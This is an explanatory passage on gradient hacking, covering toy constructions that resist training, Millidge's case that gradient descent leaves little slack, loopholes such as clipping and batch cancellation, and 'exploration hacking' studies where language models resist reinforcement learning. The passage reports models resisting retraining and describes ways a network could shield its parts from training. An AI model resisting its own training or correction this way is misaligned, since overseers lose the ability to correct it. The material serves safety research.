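With one side coordinate y and one wave, the slice is exactly the tilted sine wave. The loss −x + εy sin(kx + my) has slope −1 + εky cos(kx + my) along x, so the ripple size *a* is εk|y|. For ε = 0.0025 and k = 1, *a* is 0.5 at |y| = 200 and 1 at |y| = 400. The slice has valleys when |y| is greater than 400. At |y| = 800, the slice is the curve with *a* = 2, which has the climb of 1.37 that traps gradient descent.

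Yet this search does not get trapped, because the full one-wave landscape has no minima. With k = m = 1, at the floor of a valley in the slice, the slope along y is about as steep as the original slope along x. The search therefore moves along y, which changes the slice. A valley in a partial landscape is a trap only if the other parameters stay fixed. The full 2020 landscape has enough waves to block descent in every direction, so its valleys can be true minima.

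The 2020 search resembles Gao's convergent case if it has settled in such a valley, and the nonconvergent case if chance would eventually free it. It can't be the nonstationary case. It also isn't a gradient hacker in Hubinger's sense, because the side coordinates have no objective. Gao's provisional definition is looser and covers any region of parameter space where training tends to improve a given mesa-objective. The hills could meet that definition if an observer chose "sideways distance" as the objective after watching the run.

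The side coordinates correspond to Gao's agent parameters, but their drift has the opposite effect. In the θ example, training weakens the check because the check adds to the loss. Here, training strengthens the hills because the search is in a hollow, and moving to where the hollow is deeper lowers the loss. Gradient descent can therefore maintain a pattern that offers a small local improvement far more easily than one that relies on a penalty.

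### Attempts to build a protected part

Gao's *Obstacles to gradient hacking* describes a more ambitious design, in which a network has an honest part that does the assigned task and a malicious part that learns something else from the same inputs. For example, if the task is to classify scientific papers, the malicious part might learn to write an abstract from the body of a paper. An enforcement mechanism spoils the network's output whenever the malicious part does badly, so gradient descent can reduce the base loss by improving the malicious part.

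However, gradient descent can reduce the loss more easily by disabling the enforcement, or by altering the malicious part's task until it becomes trivial. Blocking all gradients to the enforcement would not help, because the malicious part learns through gradients that pass through the enforcement. Gao considered using staircase-shaped functions, whose slope is zero on each step, and errors from rounding very small numbers. He did not find a way for ordinary training to learn either mechanism and keep it stable, and the project did not produce a working example.

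A short proof in the thread shows that redundancy cannot protect circuits from training. It was a reply to a reader's suggestion that if two circuits do the same job, changing one leaves the output the same, so neither should receive a gradient. Suppose the circuits output u and v, and the network combines them as C(u, v). To protect both circuits, C must have zero slope in u and in v wherever u = v. If both outputs change together, C changes at a rate equal to the sum of those slopes, which is zero. C(u, u) is therefore the same for every u, so two protected circuits that agree pass no information to the rest of the network.

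*A toy model of gradient hacking* does produce a case in which training prefers the worse of two models. A good model has zero loss, and training adjusts only its share w in a mixture with a bad one. The bad model can read w, and its own loss rises as its share falls. One choice that works, with numbers picked here for illustration, is

f(w) = 0.15/(1 − w) − 0.05

The mixture's loss is (1 − w) f(w), which simplifies to 0.10 + 0.05w. Because this loss rises with w, gradient descent lowers w from any starting mixture and ends with the bad model alone, at a loss of 0.10. The good model alone would have a loss of zero, but the mixture's loss is still almost 0.15 at w = 0.99.

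This resistance depends on the bad model being fixed during training. If gradient descent could also adjust the constant 0.15, the slope with respect to that constant would be 1 at every mixture, and training would steadily reduce the failure that gives the bad model its advantage. A reader also objected that the loss of a mixture need not be a weighted average of the models' losses. For example, two models that predict y = x and y = x + 2 are both wrong about y = x + 1, but their average is exactly right. The toy's creator accepted this, but conjectured that the approximation might still hold roughly for large networks on complex tasks.

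*Challenge: construct a Gradient Hacker* poses the problem mathematically, asking for either a network that meets certain conditions or a proof that none can exist. The network must receive its own weights as input, compute its own gradient internally, and return to a chosen set of weights after any small disturbance, even though better weights exist. One reader proposed adding a layer that computes the gradient but does not affect the output, which felt like cheating to the challenge's author. Connecting the layer to the output, even very weakly, fails because the layer needs the correct answers to compute the gradient, and training then strengthens the connection until the network outputs those answers. A network whose weights are all zero is also hard to train, but it fails the test because it can be trained after a small disturbance.

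### A network that cannot learn a sine wave

In *Meta learning to gradient hack*, Pope (2021) used an optimiser to search for a resistant network instead of designing one himself. He looked for starting weights that would make a small four-layer network output 1 for every input, and keep doing so after being trained to output sin x.

Pope ran the search for 100,000 cycles. Each cycle trained the network on sin x for 70 to 120 steps, measured how far its output then was from 1, and traced that error back through all the training steps to the starting weights. Gradient descent is differentiable, so an outer optimiser can adjust the starting weights to change the result of training.

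An ordinary network began to fit the sine curve within 10 steps and had learned it by step 70. The output of Pope's network remained a flat line, which fell from about 1.68 to about 1 over 70 steps.

The fall occurs because nothing protected the last layer's bias, a constant added to its output, from training. Pope's loss was the average absolute error. A constant output above 1 is higher than every value of sin x, so the slope of the loss with respect to the bias is exactly 1. With a learning rate of 0.01 and no momentum, 70 steps lower the bias by 0.70, from 1.68 to 0.98. The outer optimiser could not stop this drift, so it had set the starting bias high enough to offset it.

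Pope first thought that enormous weights, some above 100,000, made each training step too small to matter. Hubinger asked whether 70 steps were too few. Pope then retrained the network for 10,000 steps at a learning rate 10,000 times as high, tried a different optimiser, and added a penalty that brought the weights to roughly normal sizes, but the network still did not learn the sine.

Gao roughly guessed the real cause, and Pope confirmed it by inspecting the activations. The network used ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Just before the last layer, every unit received a negative number for every input and so output zero. Small changes to the earlier weights left those zeros in place, so the slopes for those weights were also zero, and only the bias could change.

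The trick thus works only for constant functions, and training can still change the constant's value. If the inputs cover the positive and negative halves of the sine equally, further training moves the bias to zero, the constant that minimises Pope's loss. The network then fails at the original task as well as the new one. Gao added that such a unit either passes information and receives gradients or does neither, so it can shield only parts of a network that aren't in use during training.

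The experiment shows that gradient descent cannot recover from some weights, and that an optimiser can find such weights. Pope had not thought of the mechanism it found, and he considered this a bad sign for people's ability to predict what learning processes do. But the network had no goal and did nothing to defend itself. The outer optimiser did the planning, with access to all of the later training, much like the built-in planner in *Simple experiments with deceptive alignment*. Pope began the reverse experiment, in which a network that outputs sin x would resist learning a constant. That would have been far more informative, because the protected part would have had to pass information. A reader later asked for the results but got no reply.

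### How little slack gradient descent leaves

Beren Millidge made the most detailed case against gradient hacking in Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post for an AI safety company. He had also tried and failed to build toy gradient hackers, and allowed that he might just not have been creative enough. His argument concerns supervised training on data the model cannot influence, and relies on five properties of gradient descent:

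- **Simultaneous.** It updates every parameter that affects the loss, each according to its own slope.
- **Steepest.** It takes the direction that lowers the loss fastest, not just any direction that lowers it.
- **Stateless.** It gives no credit for a low loss in the past or the prospect of one later.
- **First-order.** It ignores how changes to different parameters interact.
- **Infinitesimal.** It measures the slope at the current point, so a cliff nearby has no effect on it.

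Suppose a hostile circuit makes another part of the network give wrong outputs. Gradient descent will simultaneously alter the circuit's internal workings, its inputs and outputs, the part it interferes with, and that part's effect on the final answer. The circuit can't prevent these changes by making a lower loss possible later. It also can't prevent them by making them cause a disaster, because gradient descent will set off the disaster and then train away its cause.

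The toys allow a partial test of this argument:

| Toy | Which properties it keeps | Why the pattern lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Hills that grow sideways | Nearly all, though noise disturbs the direction and the fixed step length makes the coordinates share each move | Following the hills lowers the loss locally |
| One-number goal with a planner | All five for the goal, but training never updates the planner | The planner reduces the slope to almost zero |
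| Mixture of two models | All five for the mixture, but training never updates the bad model | The bad model's penalty stays in place |
| Network that cannot learn sin x | All five | Saturated units have no slope |
| Goal with a trainable check | All five | It doesn't last, but can take very long to remove |

In toys that contain something like a hostile planner, that part is exempt from training by design. This supports Millidge's claim that gradient hackers are easy to construct when their circuitry is shielded. The hills and the saturated network need no such exemption, but neither works against the local slope, because training on the hills follows the slope and the saturated network has almost none.

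Millidge treats the short-sightedness of gradient descent as a protection against threats, yet this also makes a search miss the lower loss behind a hill. An optimiser that measured the loss further ahead could escape the 2020 valley, but it would also detect the penalty behind a sudden check and might then leave the model's goal alone.

Millidge claims that better optimisers are safer because they leave less slack for a mesa-optimiser to exploit. A gradient hacker could survive a whole training run in a region where the slopes are tiny, and methods that account for curvature would remove it sooner. The trainable check fits this claim well, since larger steps along c alone would shorten the delay, but the saturated network doesn't, because rescaling a slope of zero still gives zero. The claim also applies only to the outer optimiser, since a better search inside the model would make a wrong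 goal more dangerous.

Millidge contrasts gradient descent with methods such as genetic algorithms, which accept any change that helps overall and so let one part of a system gain at another's expense. He thinks these methods describe biological life much better. If so, Wentworth's examples from chemistry and genetics are weak evidence about networks, because the processes in them leave much more slack than gradient descent does.

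Real training differs from the ideal, and Millidge names four loopholes:

1. Developers usually clip gradients, which caps the size of an update. A circuit with enormous weights might then take very many steps to change.
2. Training averages gradients over a batch of examples, so a circuit could in theory raise the loss on some and lower it on others until the updates cancel.
3. Badly curved regions slow training down.
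4. Some architectures contain points that gradients cannot pass.

He expects that developers could spot all of these, except perhaps the second, without understanding the network in detail. Pope's first explanation of his own result resembles the clipping loophole, though the large weights turned out to be incidental. DaemonicSigil's fixed-length steps are like an extreme form of clipping.

By 2023 Pope was sceptical of the wider concern about "demons" in networks. In his objections to Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments, he noted that deep learning with many parameters is known for avoiding local minima, and suggested "attractors" as a less loaded word. If networks do develop attractors, he argued, brains probably do too, and suppressing them could be disastrous if they help to form human values. That last step is speculative. He also doubted that an inner optimiser would have many ways to influence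 training, and asked whether anyone would expect a person's visual cortex to become deceptively aligned against the task of modelling what the person sees. His 2021 network is consistent with these doubts, since its resistance to training did not come from an inner optimiser.

### When the model supplies its own training data

Millidge makes an exception for reinforcement learning, where a model's actions help determine the data it learns from. Reinforcement learning is also Gao's main example of the nonstationary case. *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* points out that training cannot reinforce a sequence of actions the model never takes, even if the model knows that the sequence would earn a high reward.

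The effect is large even in the simplest case. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and another earns nothing, and the model takes the better one with probability p. Standard training raises the log-odds of the better action at an average rate of p(1 − p). If p starts at one in a thousand, it takes about 1,000 units of time to reach one half, and if it starts at one in a million, it takes about a million. The average reward is still a fixed function of the model's single parameter, so the landscape doesn't change, and learning is slow because the model starts in a nearly flat region. But a model that understood the rewards could keep itself in that region by choosing its actions, which a network in supervised training cannot do.

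In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that language models deliberately trained to avoid high-reward actions could resist later reinforcement learning. The paper distinguishes this from gradient hacking because the model manipulates the training data rather than the optimisation itself. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) argues that current models would find it hard to resist supervised training.

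Language models can also resist training passively. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that further training tends to push aligned models back towards the behaviour they learned in pre-training, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on that account. The much larger volume of pre-training data explains this tendency without a hidden objective.
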